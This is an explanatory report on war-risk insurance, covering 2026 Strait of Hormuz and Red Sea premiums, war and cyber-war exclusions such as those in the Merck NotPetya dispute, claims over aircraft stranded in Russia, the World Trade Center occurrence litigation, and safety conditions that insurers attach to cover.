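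War-risk rates later differed even more sharply in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned armed group in Yemen, vowed to attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia. *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026) reports that in September 2026, tankers without a Saudi connection typically paid 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the ship's value, while Saudi-linked tankers calling at the port of Yanbu were quoted about 3 percent. For a $100 million ship, that is about $250,000 versus $3 million. Underwriters could infer this twelvefold difference from the Houthis' announcement, but not from past losses in the Red Sea.

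The rate is a percentage of the ship's value, so owners of more valuable ships pay more for the same voyage. Owners can negotiate a lower rate if they have a large fleet, buy other insurance from the same company or have a good claims record. Before the war, a no-claims bonus sometimes halved the bill. Underwriters may also attach safety conditions, and some required ships to pass through Hormuz at full speed.

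### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

The Strait of Hormuz connects the Persian Gulf to the open ocean. About 125 large commercial ships a day used it before the war, carrying roughly a fifth of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas, according to Reuters (2026). In late February, additional premiums averaged between 0.15 and 0.25 percent. Competition had recently pushed them down, even though some underwriters believed marine war insurance had lost money in 2025, when the Houthis destroyed several ships in the Red Sea.

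The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on Saturday, February 28, 2026. Iran responded with missiles and drones, which damaged ships as well as military targets. Chow (2026) reported in *Marine Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover as Iran Conflict Escalates* that at least 150 vessels had anchored in and around the Strait of Hormuz by Sunday.

The best-known cancellations came from protection and indemnity clubs, the mutuals through which shipowners insure their liabilities. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which covers 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. All twelve gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling parts of their war cover in the Gulf, according to Dyson (2026). Captive International's *Insurers cancel war-risk cover as war rages across Persian Gulf* (2026) attributed three clubs' decisions to reinsurers being less willing to cover war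 risk. The notices applied to risks that the clubs do not share with one another, mainly the liabilities of charterers, the companies that hire ships. The clubs' main mutual cover continued. Lloyd's List expected most clubs to offer the cancelled cover again, at an extra charge, by the time it lapsed on March 5.

The Joint War Committee met on March 2 and published a wider list the next day. Reuters' *London Marine Insurance Market Widens Risk Zone in Middle East* (2026) reported that the new list added the waters around Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. The Lloyd's Market Association explains that the committee added countries with American bases because Iran now considered them targets. The committee had left the list unchanged during a shorter round of fighting in 2025.

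A ceasefire began on April 8, but some fighting continued. On June 17 the two governments signed an interim agreement to end the war, and the next day 25 commercial ships passed through the strait, the most since April 18, according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). Insurers added capacity. Chubb, which also manages a reinsurance facility backed by the US government, formed a consortium with Lloyd's syndicates that offered up to $200 million of cover for a ship and its liabilities and another $200 million for its cargo.

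The calm lasted about three weeks. After new attacks in early July, brokers received fewer requests for quotes (Bloomberg, *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back*, 2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, recorded eight ships hit between July 13 and 20 (S&P Global, *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks*, 2026). By early September the June agreement had expired and the two sides were fighting again (Rosanes, *Hormuz war-risk rates face fresh pressure as Iran-US clashes resume*, 2026).

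The table gives the additional premiums that brokers and other market participants reported for passing through the strait.

| Date in 2026 | Share of the ship's value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 0.15–0.25% | Lloyd's List |
| Early March | 1.5–3% | Lloyd's List |
| Late March | 1–5% from one firm, 3.5–10% from another | Jackson |
| June, before the agreement | 4.5–6% | Lin |
| June, after the agreement | 3–4% | Lin |
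| Early July, before new attacks | Below 2% | Bloomberg |
| July 9 | 2–6% | Bloomberg |
| July 22 | 7.5–10% | S&P Global |
| Late September | 6–9% | Saul |

For a $100 million tanker, the premium was $250,000 at the pre-war rate of 0.25 percent. At 5 percent it was $5 million, and at the 10 percent that some underwriters asked in July it was $10 million. At the late-September rates of 6 to 9 percent, a single transit cost $6 million to $9 million, 24 to 36 times the pre-war premium.

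### Why the reported rates disagree

Reported rates differ partly because they cover different voyages. On March 3, Dyson reported rates of up to 1 percent, but only for Gulf voyages that avoided the strait. In late March, *War risk insurance cost off highs but still elevated in Persian Gulf* (Mohindru, 2026) reported that the rate for seven days in the Gulf had fallen from 2.5 percent to 1 percent. In the same week, a broker told Jackson that transits of the strait cost 3.5 to 10 percent.

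Premiums also vary by type of ship. Lin (2026), in *IMO chief urges governments to curb high insurance rates, prompts insurers' backlash*, cites European tanker sources who reported premiums of 5 to 5.75 percent for crude oil tankers and 7 to 9 percent for tankers carrying refined products. The article also gives two brokers' estimates of the average premium in early June. Marsh's estimate of 4.5 to 6 percent fits the crude tanker figures, while BRS's estimate of about 10 percent is closer to those for product tankers.

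The highest figures are often asking prices that few owners paid. One underwriter reported in March that owners were accepting fewer than 1 percent of Hormuz quotes. In July, when quotes sometimes exceeded 10 percent, Insurance Day's *Hormuz war risk premiums surpass 10%* (2026) reported that few shipowners seemed to be buying at that level. Some underwriters stopped offering no-claims bonuses when the war began, but by July owners often received large ones again. With a 50 percent bonus, an owner charged 6 percent would end up paying 3 percent if the ship arrived safely.

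Rates can also be misleading when periods of cover differ. A 2 percent premium for seven days costs less per day than a 1 percent premium for two days. Lin reported that shorter periods of cover and the wider listed areas had raised shipping companies' total bills, on top of the increase in rates.

Some executives also quote cargo premiums, which are percentages of the cargo's value rather than the ship's. *Iran war sends Strait of Hormuz oil transit costs soaring* (Lerh) reports that Paul Bradshaw of the Emirates National Oil Company said in September that cargo insurance cost up to 5 or 6 percent of the cargo's value, or about $10 million. That implies a cargo worth around $200 million, so a 5 percent premium on the cargo can cost twice as much as a 5 percent premium on the ship. Bradshaw put the total cost of a transit at $10 million to $20 million.

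### Comparison with the tanker war of the 1980s

Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of tankers during their war in the 1980s. War-risk rates reached 5 percent for an extended period, according to Lloyd's List, while Daniel Tadros of American Club gave Lin a range of 5 to 7.5 percent. When Tadros made the comparison in June 2026, the Hormuz rate was 3 to 4 percent, so cover looked cheaper than in the 1980s, but a month later it looked more expensive. The late September range of 6 to 9 percent overlaps with the upper part of Tadros's range.

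The comparison is only approximate, because the 2026 figures are mostly quotes before discounts and the older ones may not be. The speed of repricing is easier to compare. In the 1980s Lloyd's opened on Saturday mornings to handle the extra business. Marcus Baker of Marsh told S&P Global that instant news and ship tracking now let rates adjust with a speed and frequency never seen before. In March, one broker said rates were moving up and down almost every hour.

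### What a 5 percent premium implies about the danger

If an underwriter insures 20 transits by $100 million tankers and charges 5 percent of the ship's value for each, the premiums total $100 million, enough to replace one tanker. The underwriter breaks even if one transit in 20 ends in a total loss, before commissions, other expenses and the cost of capital. A 0.25 percent premium breaks even at one total loss in 400 transits, and a 10 percent premium at one in ten. If the underwriter refunds half the premium for ships that arrive safely, a 5 percent premium breaks even at about one total loss in 39 transits.

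Checking these figures against events requires counts of attacks and transits, and both are uncertain. The IMO had confirmed 68 incidents by late August, including some in waters near the Gulf, according to Oman Observer's *Six months of war* (2026). UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British agency that monitors threats to shipping, classed 47 of them as attacks. The Lloyd's Market Association reports almost 100 attacks on commercial ships.

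Transits are harder to count because many ships turn off the transponders that broadcast their position. In early September, ship trackers saw about 12 commodity vessels a day in the strait. A few weeks later, JPMorgan estimated oil flows through the Gulf at 17.5 million barrels a day (Longley, 2026, *No Lights, No Radio*). That would fill nearly nine supertankers a day, and each must also make the return trip. Even if pipelines carried some of the oil around the strait, trackers were probably missing much of the traffic.

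The week of heavy attacks in July allows a rough comparison of quoted rates with losses. S&P Global counted 16 visible transits on July 20 and 10 on July 21. If those two days were typical, there were 80 to 128 visible transits from July 13 to 20, and the eight ships hit were 6 to 10 percent of them. The rate quoted on July 22, 7.5 to 10 percent, would have roughly covered losses if every hit had destroyed a ship and no ships had sailed unseen. Neither assumption is realistic. If an average hit cost a fifth of the ship's value, the expected loss was 1.3 to 2 percent per visible transit, and less once unseen ships are counted.

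A longer period gives a similar result. By early October, according to US Central Command, American forces had helped "thousands of ships" through the strait. If that meant only 2,000 transits, and all of the roughly 100 attacks were on ships in transit, the attack rate was 5 percent. Claims would then equal a 5 percent premium only if every attack caused a total loss. *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge* (Sellers, 2026) reported a second ship lost on October 14, but even ten total losses in 2,000 transits would be a loss rate of 0.5 percent.

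The danger changed greatly over the period these averages cover. In the week of March 11 to 17, official monitors counted only 18 transits by cargo ships with their transponders on, and Iran had damaged about 20 vessels since the war began. An underwriter quoting that week could not have known that thousands of ships would later get through with American help. A price could also quickly become too low. Because of the attacks in July, an underwriter who had accepted 2 percent at the start of that month might have been covering a much more dangerous voyage a week later.

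Insurers have another reason to charge more than the expected cost of attacks. War policies often treat a ship as a total loss if a conflict traps it for a set period, usually six or twelve months. In early March about 1,000 vessels were trapped in the Gulf. Any ship still there at the end of August had been trapped for six months, and any that remain will reach twelve months at the end of February 2027. If 100 ships worth $100 million each stayed long enough to count as total losses, insurers could owe $10 billion, equal to 2,000 premiums of $5 million. Being able to revoke cover does little to protect insurers from this accumulation, because raising the price of new voyages into the Gulf doesn't reduce what they could owe on ships already trapped there.

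In July, the IMO and marine insurers publicly disagreed over whether premiums were too high. On July 8 the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, complained that prices were not falling as conditions improved and urged governments to press insurers. The International Union of Marine Insurance replied the next day that prices reflected risk and were well below their peak. Within two weeks, renewed attacks had pushed quotes back to 7.5 percent and above. Insurers were right that the danger had not passed, but judging by the attack counts, their rates also seem to have included a large margin over the expected damage to ships.

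### Whether insurers closed the strait

In the first week of the war, many commentators blamed insurers for stopping traffic through the strait. Morgan (2026) wrote in *When the Underwriters Blinked* that "the withdrawal of a piece of paper" had shut the strait, but acknowledged that insurers had not cancelled all cover. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents London underwriters, replied that ships were staying away because of safety concerns and that insurance was still available.

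The timing is evidence against the simplest version of the claim. The 150 ships had anchored by Sunday, March 1, four days before the clubs' cancellations were due to take effect. *Strait of Hormuz Enters Active Crisis* (Schuler, 2026) reported that missiles and drones had struck five commercial vessels in the area by Monday. In addition, the cancelled policies mainly covered charterers' liabilities. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, hull war cover in London remained in place throughout.

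Insurers can keep a ship out of a listed area without cancelling its cover, however, because the ship needs a new agreement for each voyage there and underwriters can refuse to quote. Some refused in the first days of March, and one major insurer told Lloyd's List that it was not quoting for the Middle East at all. David Smith of the broker McGill and Partners told Dyson on March 3 that the owner of a tanker bound for the strait might struggle to find a willing underwriter. Banks that finance ships typically forbid them to enter such waters uninsured, so a few days without quotes could have stopped some owners who were prepared to take the risk.

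By late March the shortage had eased. Mohindru reported that insurance was available and that owners cited the danger to their crews as a reason for staying away. In June, when the two governments announced their deal, MarineLink's *Global Shippers* (2026) reported that shippers in Asia and Europe would return once they were sure it was safe, and wanted details about mine clearance. Lin found war cover readily available on June 23, but only 35 ships had passed through the strait the day before, compared with a daily average of 135 in February. In July, Baker estimated that insurers worldwide could provide $2.5 billion to $3 billion of hull cover, enough to insure a $100 million ship at least 25 times over.

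War cover can be available but too expensive, so an owner who turns down a 5 percent quote may be objecting to the price rather than the danger. Freight rates help to show whether the price was reason enough to stay away. On February 27 a supertanker could earn $46.04 a tonne for carrying 265,000 tonnes of crude from the Gulf to China, or about $12.2 million for the voyage. By March 3 the assessed rate was $124.14 a tonne, or $32.9 million. For a tanker worth $100 million, a 5 percent premium is $5 million, and the increase of about $20.7 million would have paid it four times over. On July 10 freight was still about $7.6 million a voyage above its pre-war level, which is also more than $5 million. The premium alone was therefore not a good reason to keep such a tanker away.

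Owners of tankers carrying refined products found war premiums harder to absorb because their freight rates had risen less. S&P Global's *Hormuz insurance costs deter clean tankers more than crude carriers* (2026) reported BRS's view that the premiums were too high for smaller ships. Insurance costs probably prevented some of these owners' voyages even when the crew would have sailed.

Owners also faced a legal risk over tolls in the strait. Iran set up an authority to collect them and warned ships to follow its instructions or risk attack. The United States imposed sanctions on that authority in May, so anyone who paid it could face penalties. Insurers had to add a clause on tolls to their policies.

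By autumn, oil was moving again even though insurance was still expensive. The US military had been helping shippers plan routes and avoid mines since early summer, and tankers crossed at night without lights, close to the coast of Oman. In early October, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs estimated that crude exports from the Middle East were returning toward pre-war levels, a week after sources had put the Hormuz premium at 6 to 9 percent. Some companies had chosen to go without insurance. Pankaj Khanna, who runs the shipping group Heidmar, said in September that the Strait of Hormuz was easier than the Red Sea because the United States was providing some protection in the strait. Yet the premium for a Saudi-linked tanker was two to three times as high at Hormuz as at Yanbu, on the Red Sea.

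## Political violence cover and the drafting of exclusions

Shipowners buy war policies because ordinary hull policies exclude war. London insurers introduced that exclusion in the eighteenth century, as war became a greater danger to shipping, according to an expert witness in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a case decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Property insurers on land also exclude war, so the owner of a factory or hotel needs a separate policy, known as political violence cover, to be protected from it.

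### What an exclusion does

Suppose a factory has $100 million of property insurance and a riot does $40 million of damage. If the policy excludes riot, the insurer pays nothing. If the policy has a $10 million sub-limit for riot (a lower limit for one cause or place), the insurer pays $10 million. If cover depends on a condition, such as guards at the gate, the insurer pays $40 million if the owner has met it and may otherwise refuse to pay. If the insurer covers riot in full but charges a high price, it pays $40 million. Only the exclusion leaves the owner with the whole loss regardless of what the owner did or was willing to spend.

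Exclusions matter most in an "all risks" policy, which covers physical loss from any cause that it does not exclude. In New Jersey, as in many other places, the policyholder must show that a loss falls within the policy, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

Insurers exclude some risks because of accumulation. A war, like an earthquake, could destroy most of the buildings an insurer covers in a city.

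Insurers exclude other losses because those losses are not accidental. An owner who burns down their own factory should not collect on it, and machines are certain to wear out. A stranger's deliberate attack is still an accident from the victim's point of view, so insurers can cover arson and terrorism. But once an army has surrounded a city, damage there is no longer a matter of chance, and few insurers would sell new cover.

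A third reason is that nobody will estimate the probability. In an earlier case about Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, the New Jersey court explained that war exclusions remove liability where "it is impossible to evaluate the risks". Premiums based on civilian accidents and deaths do not account for the risks of combat.

One insurer may separately sell the cover that another excludes. A specialist can track its exposure in each city, charge more in dangerous places and keep the right to cancel, while property owners in safer places do not have to pay for other people's war risk. Aviation insurers separate war cover in this way, and that cover stayed in place through the 2026 fighting in the Middle East. Rosanes (2026), in *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact*, reports that insurers mostly negotiated new premiums instead of issuing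 notices to exclude the region, an approach they had learned from the war in Ukraine.

### From riot to war between states

Political violence policies cover some or all of the following perils. Exact definitions vary from policy to policy.

| Peril | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Strikes, riots and civil commotion | Crowds damage property without an organised attempt to take power |
| Terrorism and sabotage | People use violence for political, religious or ideological ends |
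| Insurrection, rebellion, revolution and coup | An organised group tries to overthrow the government |
| Civil war | Organised forces within a country fight for control of it |
| War | The armed forces of states fight each other |

Ordinary property policies often cover riot. Many stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, and nearly all exclude the perils in the last three rows. An owner can buy cover for terrorism alone or for the whole range.

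The boundaries are hard to apply because they depend on who caused the damage and why. The court in the Merck case reviewed several examples. Hijackers diverted a Pan American airliner to Beirut and later blew it up. The war exclusion did not apply because they were not acting for a government. For the same reason, an American appeals court ruled in 2019 that rockets fired by Hamas from Gaza were not "war". The exclusion did apply when a parachute flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down, because an aircraft had dropped the flare as part of a military operation, even though nobody had aimed at the plant.

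An owner with only terrorism cover could therefore find after an attack that it counts as an insurrection and isn't covered. A policy that covers the whole range of political violence avoids most such disputes, because the insurer has to pay whichever label fits.

Location affects the terms as well as the price. A hotel beside a parliament is a more likely target than one in the suburbs, and it may stand next to other buildings that the same insurer covers. The area at risk depends on the peril. A truck bomb damages a few streets, but a riot can spread across a city and a war can reach a whole country.

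Suppose an insurer can afford to lose $200 million in one city, where it covers ten buildings worth $50 million each. If the buildings are too far apart for one bomb to destroy two of them, a bomb can cost the insurer at most $50 million, so it can offer every owner full terrorism cover. A civil war could destroy all ten and cost it $500 million. To stay within $200 million, the insurer could set a sub-limit of $20 million per building for civil war. An eleventh owner would then get no civil war cover unless the insurer bought reinsurance or reduced what it offered the others.

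### War on land, war at sea and the five powers

In the late 1930s, after aerial bombing in the Spanish Civil War showed how much damage a modern air force could do to a city, London insurers agreed not to cover war damage on land. They continued to cover ships, which are spread out over the oceans, pass through a danger zone in days and can change course. Buildings cannot move, and thousands of them stand within range of the same guns and aircraft. War cover for cargo still generally begins when the goods are on board and ends when they leave the ship, or soon after it reaches port. Specialist insurers now sell some war cover on land, but usually with low limits.

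Insuring ships against war has the advantage that they can usually sail away from danger. They could not leave the Persian Gulf in March 2026. In a world war they would be in danger in every ocean, so the standard London war clauses for ships end cover automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Russia and China.

The clause takes effect even if the insurer gives no notice and the countries do not declare war. It applies even to a neutral country's ship on the other side of the world. If the policy only excluded a war between major powers, the owner would still have cover against pirates or a mine left over from a local conflict, but the clause ends the whole war policy, so the owner loses that cover too.

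Neither Russia's invasion of Ukraine nor the 2026 war with Iran triggered the clause, because each pitted only one of the five powers against a country outside the list. Naming the countries makes the clause easier to apply than a general reference to a "major war", but it does not settle how much fighting counts as an outbreak of war. If American and Russian aircraft exchanged fire for an afternoon, shipowners and insurers could disagree about whether any ship in the world still had war cover.

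### Old war wording and a new kind of attack

The drugmaker Merck had 26 all-risks property policies that together provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly covered damage to data and software but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

On June 27, 2017, malware known as NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's network within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. Intruders had planted it in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. The malware encrypted files, displayed a ransom demand and spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack, and most of the insurers refused to pay.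 When the case reached the appeals court, eight insurers were still contesting $699,475,000, just under 40 percent of Merck's cover.

The insurers argued that "hostile" meant showing ill will or a desire to harm, so the exclusion applied to any such act by a government. The wording partly supported them, because it listed "hostile" separately from "warlike" and applied in peacetime. But in May 2023 the court ruled that the exclusion required military action. An attack on an accounting firm with civilian customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it, so the judges did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

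The age of the wording also counted against the insurers. Phrases like "hostile or warlike action" had appeared in war exclusions since the 1950s. The trial judge noted that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and had not changed the language, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. An insurer could meet the same objection if it relied on wording from before the spread of AI to exclude a loss caused by an AI system.

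The appeals court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024. The Supreme Court of New Jersey then dismissed the case by agreement, without ruling on the exclusion's wording.

Insurers were more successful in a dispute over physical sabotage. In July 2026 a judge ruled that Nord Stream's insurers did not have to pay €580 million for the explosions that ruptured its gas pipelines (de Paoli, 2026, *Insurers Avoid €580 Million Hit From Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts*). The insurers had argued that the sabotage was an act of war by a government (Tahir, 2026, *Judge rules Nord Stream insurers do not need to pay out*).

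### The cyber-war clauses at Lloyd's

In August 2022, before the Merck appeal was over, Lloyd's told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. These policies differ from Merck's property insurance, but they expose insurers to the same kind of event. Turk (2024), the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's, explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* that states may design attacks to disrupt other states, which could cause losses across many policies at once.

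Turk sorts the market's clauses into seven types. For each of the first four, the table shows whether a policy with that type of clause would still cover a loss from a state-backed attack.

| Clause | Attack outside a war, no state seriously impaired | Attack outside a war, loss inside an impaired state | Attack outside a war, loss elsewhere | Attack as part of a war, loss outside the warring states |
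|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Type 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Type 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Type 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Type 5 changes the test for serious impairment, Type 6 is for temporary exemptions, and Type 7 is for policies with no clause or one that does not meet the 2022 requirements. Lloyd's has barred Type 4 from new and renewed policies since January 2025. A syndicate that wants to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war must now grant that cover distinctly, for example through a separate product.

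The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated January 2023, shows how a Type 3 clause works. It defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, so a cyberattack alone is not a war. It excludes any cyber operation that a state carries out as part of a war or in immediate preparation for one. It also excludes an operation that does major harm to a state's security, or to its functioning by disrupting essential services such as banks, hospitals or utilities. The second exclusion does not apply to the policyholder's computers outside the affected state.

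If Merck had bought a policy with this clause, its payout could have depended on whether NotPetya was "part of" a war. Suppose that $10 million of a $700 million loss occurred in Ukraine, and that NotPetya did major harm to the Ukrainian state. If the attack was separate from the fighting under way in eastern Ukraine since 2014, the insurer could exclude the $10 million and would owe $690 million. If it was part of a war, the insurer would owe nothing. The new clause is clearer than "hostile or warlike action", but a court would still have to decide whether a cyberattack belonged to a conflict that both sides might describe differently.

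The insurer must also show that a state was responsible. In *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons predicts disputes, because tracing an attack to a state is technically difficult. Governments may be slow to name a culprit, or may not want to reveal what their intelligence agencies know. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

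Clauses differ in how they deal with this delay. An earlier version of the association's model, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, gives the most weight to a finding by the government of the country where the affected computers are. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. The 2023 version drops this priority and has the insurer and policyholder consider whatever reasonable evidence they have. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) requires the insurer to prove attribution by other means if the government does not attribute the operation within a reasonable time. A policyholder may prefer Munich Re's approach because the insurer cannot simply wait for an official statement. However, an insurer without access to secret intelligence may be unable to prove its case.

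State involvement is also an imperfect test for accumulation. Turk acknowledges that some state-backed attacks pose no risk to the wider market and that some other events can pose one. A Type 1 clause would exclude a government's theft of one company's files, which threatens no insurer's solvency, but none of the clauses would exclude a criminal gang's attack on software that thousands of policyholders share. Some syndicates also thought the rules put them at a commercial disadvantage against insurers outside Lloyd's, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

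### Aircraft stranded in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying many aircraft leased from foreign companies. The owners demanded them back but did not get them. Six claims against insurers went to trial together in London, covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025).

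Each owner had an all-risks policy, which covered any cause except defined war risks, and a war-risks policy, which covered only those risks. Together the two policies should leave no gap, but each group of insurers has a reason to blame a cause that the other group covers. The war insurers could argue that the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the planes, while the all-risks insurers could argue that the Russian government had prevented their return.

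Both explanations could be partly true. When a loss has several causes, English courts look for the proximate cause, which is the dominant one and not necessarily the latest. In June 2025 Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the owners had lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, when Russia banned their export. He found that the ban was the proximate cause, so the war insurers had to pay.

Whether the all-risks or the war cover applied made a difference of almost $1 billion to AerCap, the largest owner. AerCap had sought about $2 billion under its all-risks cover, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It received $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines under its war cover, which had a lower limit, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026).

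Under a doctrine called the "grip of the peril", an insurer can owe money for a loss completed after cover has ended, if the danger took hold while the policy was in force. Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* explains that the judge, Butcher, applied it from March 5, when the Russian government began a series of measures to keep the planes, to March 10. The doctrine limits the protection that insurers get from cancelling at short notice, because cancelling may be too late once an event has started to affect the policyholder's property.

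The award is not final. On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeal gave Fidelis, Chubb and Lloyd's permission to appeal, according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal in AerCap Ireland Ltd v AIG*. They dispute whether the aircraft were a total loss and the meaning of the owners' "contingent" cover, which pays when an owner cannot recover under the airline's own insurance. They have not challenged the finding on cause, so if they win, AerCap could lose its award without being able to claim from the all-risks insurers instead.

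Aircraft owners have also gone to trial against the companies that reinsured the airlines' policies, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. The reinsurers say that Russian law bars the owners from claiming directly.

### One attack or two

Courts had to decide whether the World Trade Center attack was one "occurrence" or two under the property insurance, which had a limit of $3.5 billion per occurrence. The damage far exceeded that limit, so a finding of two occurrences could have doubled the insurers' bill to $7 billion.

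The broker, Willis, had sent insurers its own draft policy, the WilProp form, which treated all losses from "one cause or … one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. Travelers, which was to provide part of the first layer, insisted on its own form, which did not define "occurrence". Willis listed more than 76 differences between the two forms for the negotiations but did not include the missing definition.

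Almost none of the roughly two dozen insurers had issued a final policy by September 11. Most had issued only binders, short temporary contracts that provide cover while the parties finish the full text, so the courts had to work out which form each binder had adopted. In the 2003 appeal, reproduced in OpenJurist's *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, judges found that three insurers had used WilProp. Under that form, two planes that struck sixteen minutes apart under one coordinated plan were at least a "series of similar causes", so these insurers owed one limit. The Travelers binder was ambiguous, and a jury would have to decide what the parties had meant.

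Juries then reached different verdicts for different insurers. In 2004 one jury found that nearly half of the insurers had agreed to WilProp or its equivalent and owed a single limit, according to Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts* (2006). That December a second jury found that nine others, whose cover followed the Travelers form, owed for two occurrences. Pasich (2005), in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, valued that verdict at up to $1.1 billion. An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006. Claims Journal reported that the court saw no error in the difference, because the forms were different and the parties had been at different stages of negotiation.

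The owners could collect at most $4.68 billion. Insurers had paid more than half of that by May 2007, when a $2 billion settlement ended the dispute, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Spitzer spearheads $2 billion deal settling all World Trade Center claims* (2007).

Policyholders sometimes benefit when their losses count as fewer occurrences. If rioters do $1 million of damage at each of an owner's 20 shops, and the policy has a $1 million deductible for each occurrence, the owner collects $19 million if the riots are one occurrence and nothing if they are 20. Insurers often reduce uncertainty about the count with an hours clause, which treats all riot damage within a set period, such as 72 hours, as one event. The contract has to include this definition before the loss, because afterwards each side will favor the count that benefits it.

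### Cover where it is most needed

Policyholders complain that exclusions remove cover where they need it most. A large company can often pay for an ordinary fire from its own funds, and buys insurance mainly for a loss that could ruin it. In *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), the law firm Allens considers war-related cyber losses a significant risk for policyholders, at a time when broad war exclusions are becoming standard in cyber insurance. In the Merck case, associations of manufacturers and hospitals warned that the insurers' broad reading of the war exclusion could weaken many other kinds of policy.

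Insurers reply that coverage is worth little if they cannot pay the claims. Suppose an insurer with $500 million of capital has sold 1,000 cyber policies with limits of $5 million each. If one attack caused a full loss on every policy, the insurer would owe $5 billion and could pay only 10% of it. Customers with unrelated claims, such as for a stolen laptop, would have to share the same inadequate funds.

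This argument justifies capping the insurer's possible loss, but not necessarily excluding the risk entirely. With a sub-limit of $250,000 for state-backed attacks, the same insurer would owe at most $250 million, half of its capital. Each customer would get only 5 percent of its normal limit, which may be too little to be worth buying, but some would prefer it to nothing. An insurer that refuses to offer even this much cover needs another reason, such as being unable to estimate the probability of an attack.

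Insurers don't need to leave an exclusion vague to stay solvent. If a court reads a vague exclusion narrowly, the insurer owes money for a risk that it did not price and may not have held capital against, while a broad reading means the buyer learns too late that it needed another policy. The dispute can also take years to resolve. Merck's last insurers settled six and a half years after the NotPetya cyberattack.

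## Safety conditions that insurers attach to cover

If the policyholder takes precautions, an insurer can sometimes cover a risk that it would otherwise exclude. A shipowner might have to hire guards, and a reactor operator might have to let the insurer's engineers inspect the plant. Insurance with such conditions could make disasters rarer as well as pay for them, provided the conditions reduce risk by more than moral hazard raises it.

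### How an insurer can change behaviour

| Method | What the insurer does | What the policyholder risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to sell cover until a hazard is gone | All cover |
| Warranty or condition precedent | Makes payment depend on a stated precaution | The claim |
| Graded discount | Charges less for each precaution | The discount |
| Inspection | Checks the site, then adjusts the price or terms | A higher price or loss of cover |
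| Control of the response | Chooses or approves negotiators, lawyers or repairers after an incident | Reimbursement |
| Advice | Recommends a precaution | Nothing |

Refusal is most powerful when a law or a lender requires insurance, because the policyholder then has to fix the hazard or stop operating.

A condition precedent is a step that the policyholder must take before the insurer owes anything, such as reporting a loss within 14 days. A warranty is a promise about the risk itself, and English courts used to enforce warranties strictly. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), an owner had warranted that a ship would leave Liverpool with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and took on six more at Anglesey a few hours later. The ship was later captured, and the court held that the insurer owed nothing, although the brief shortage had not contributed to the loss. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015,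 a breach only suspends cover until the policyholder puts it right, so the same ship would have regained its cover at Anglesey.

Graded discounts leave the choice to the policyholder. Suppose sprinklers would reduce a factory's expected claims by $20,000 a year, and the insurer offers that amount as a discount. An owner who can install them for $12,000 a year will do so. An owner whose old building would need $50,000 of work a year will pay the higher premium instead. A warranty would force both to install sprinklers or go without cover. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, compare such premiums to a tax on risk and consider them more efficient than a uniform rule. But the insurer has to estimate the $20,000 reduction in claims, which is much harder for a kind of loss that has never happened.

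Insurers also need to check whether policyholders have taken the precautions they describe. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that it is often cheapest to accept the answers on an application and check them only if there is a claim. If 1,000 customers make ten claims a year and a check costs $5,000, checking only those who claim costs $50,000 a year, compared with $5 million to check everyone. An insurer that finds a material falsehood can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This method works poorly for rare catastrophes. If a customer has a one-in-1,000 chance of a claim each year, a false answer will probably go unnoticed for centuries, and discovering it after the disaster protects the insurer but not the victims. For such risks, the insurer has to inspect in advance.

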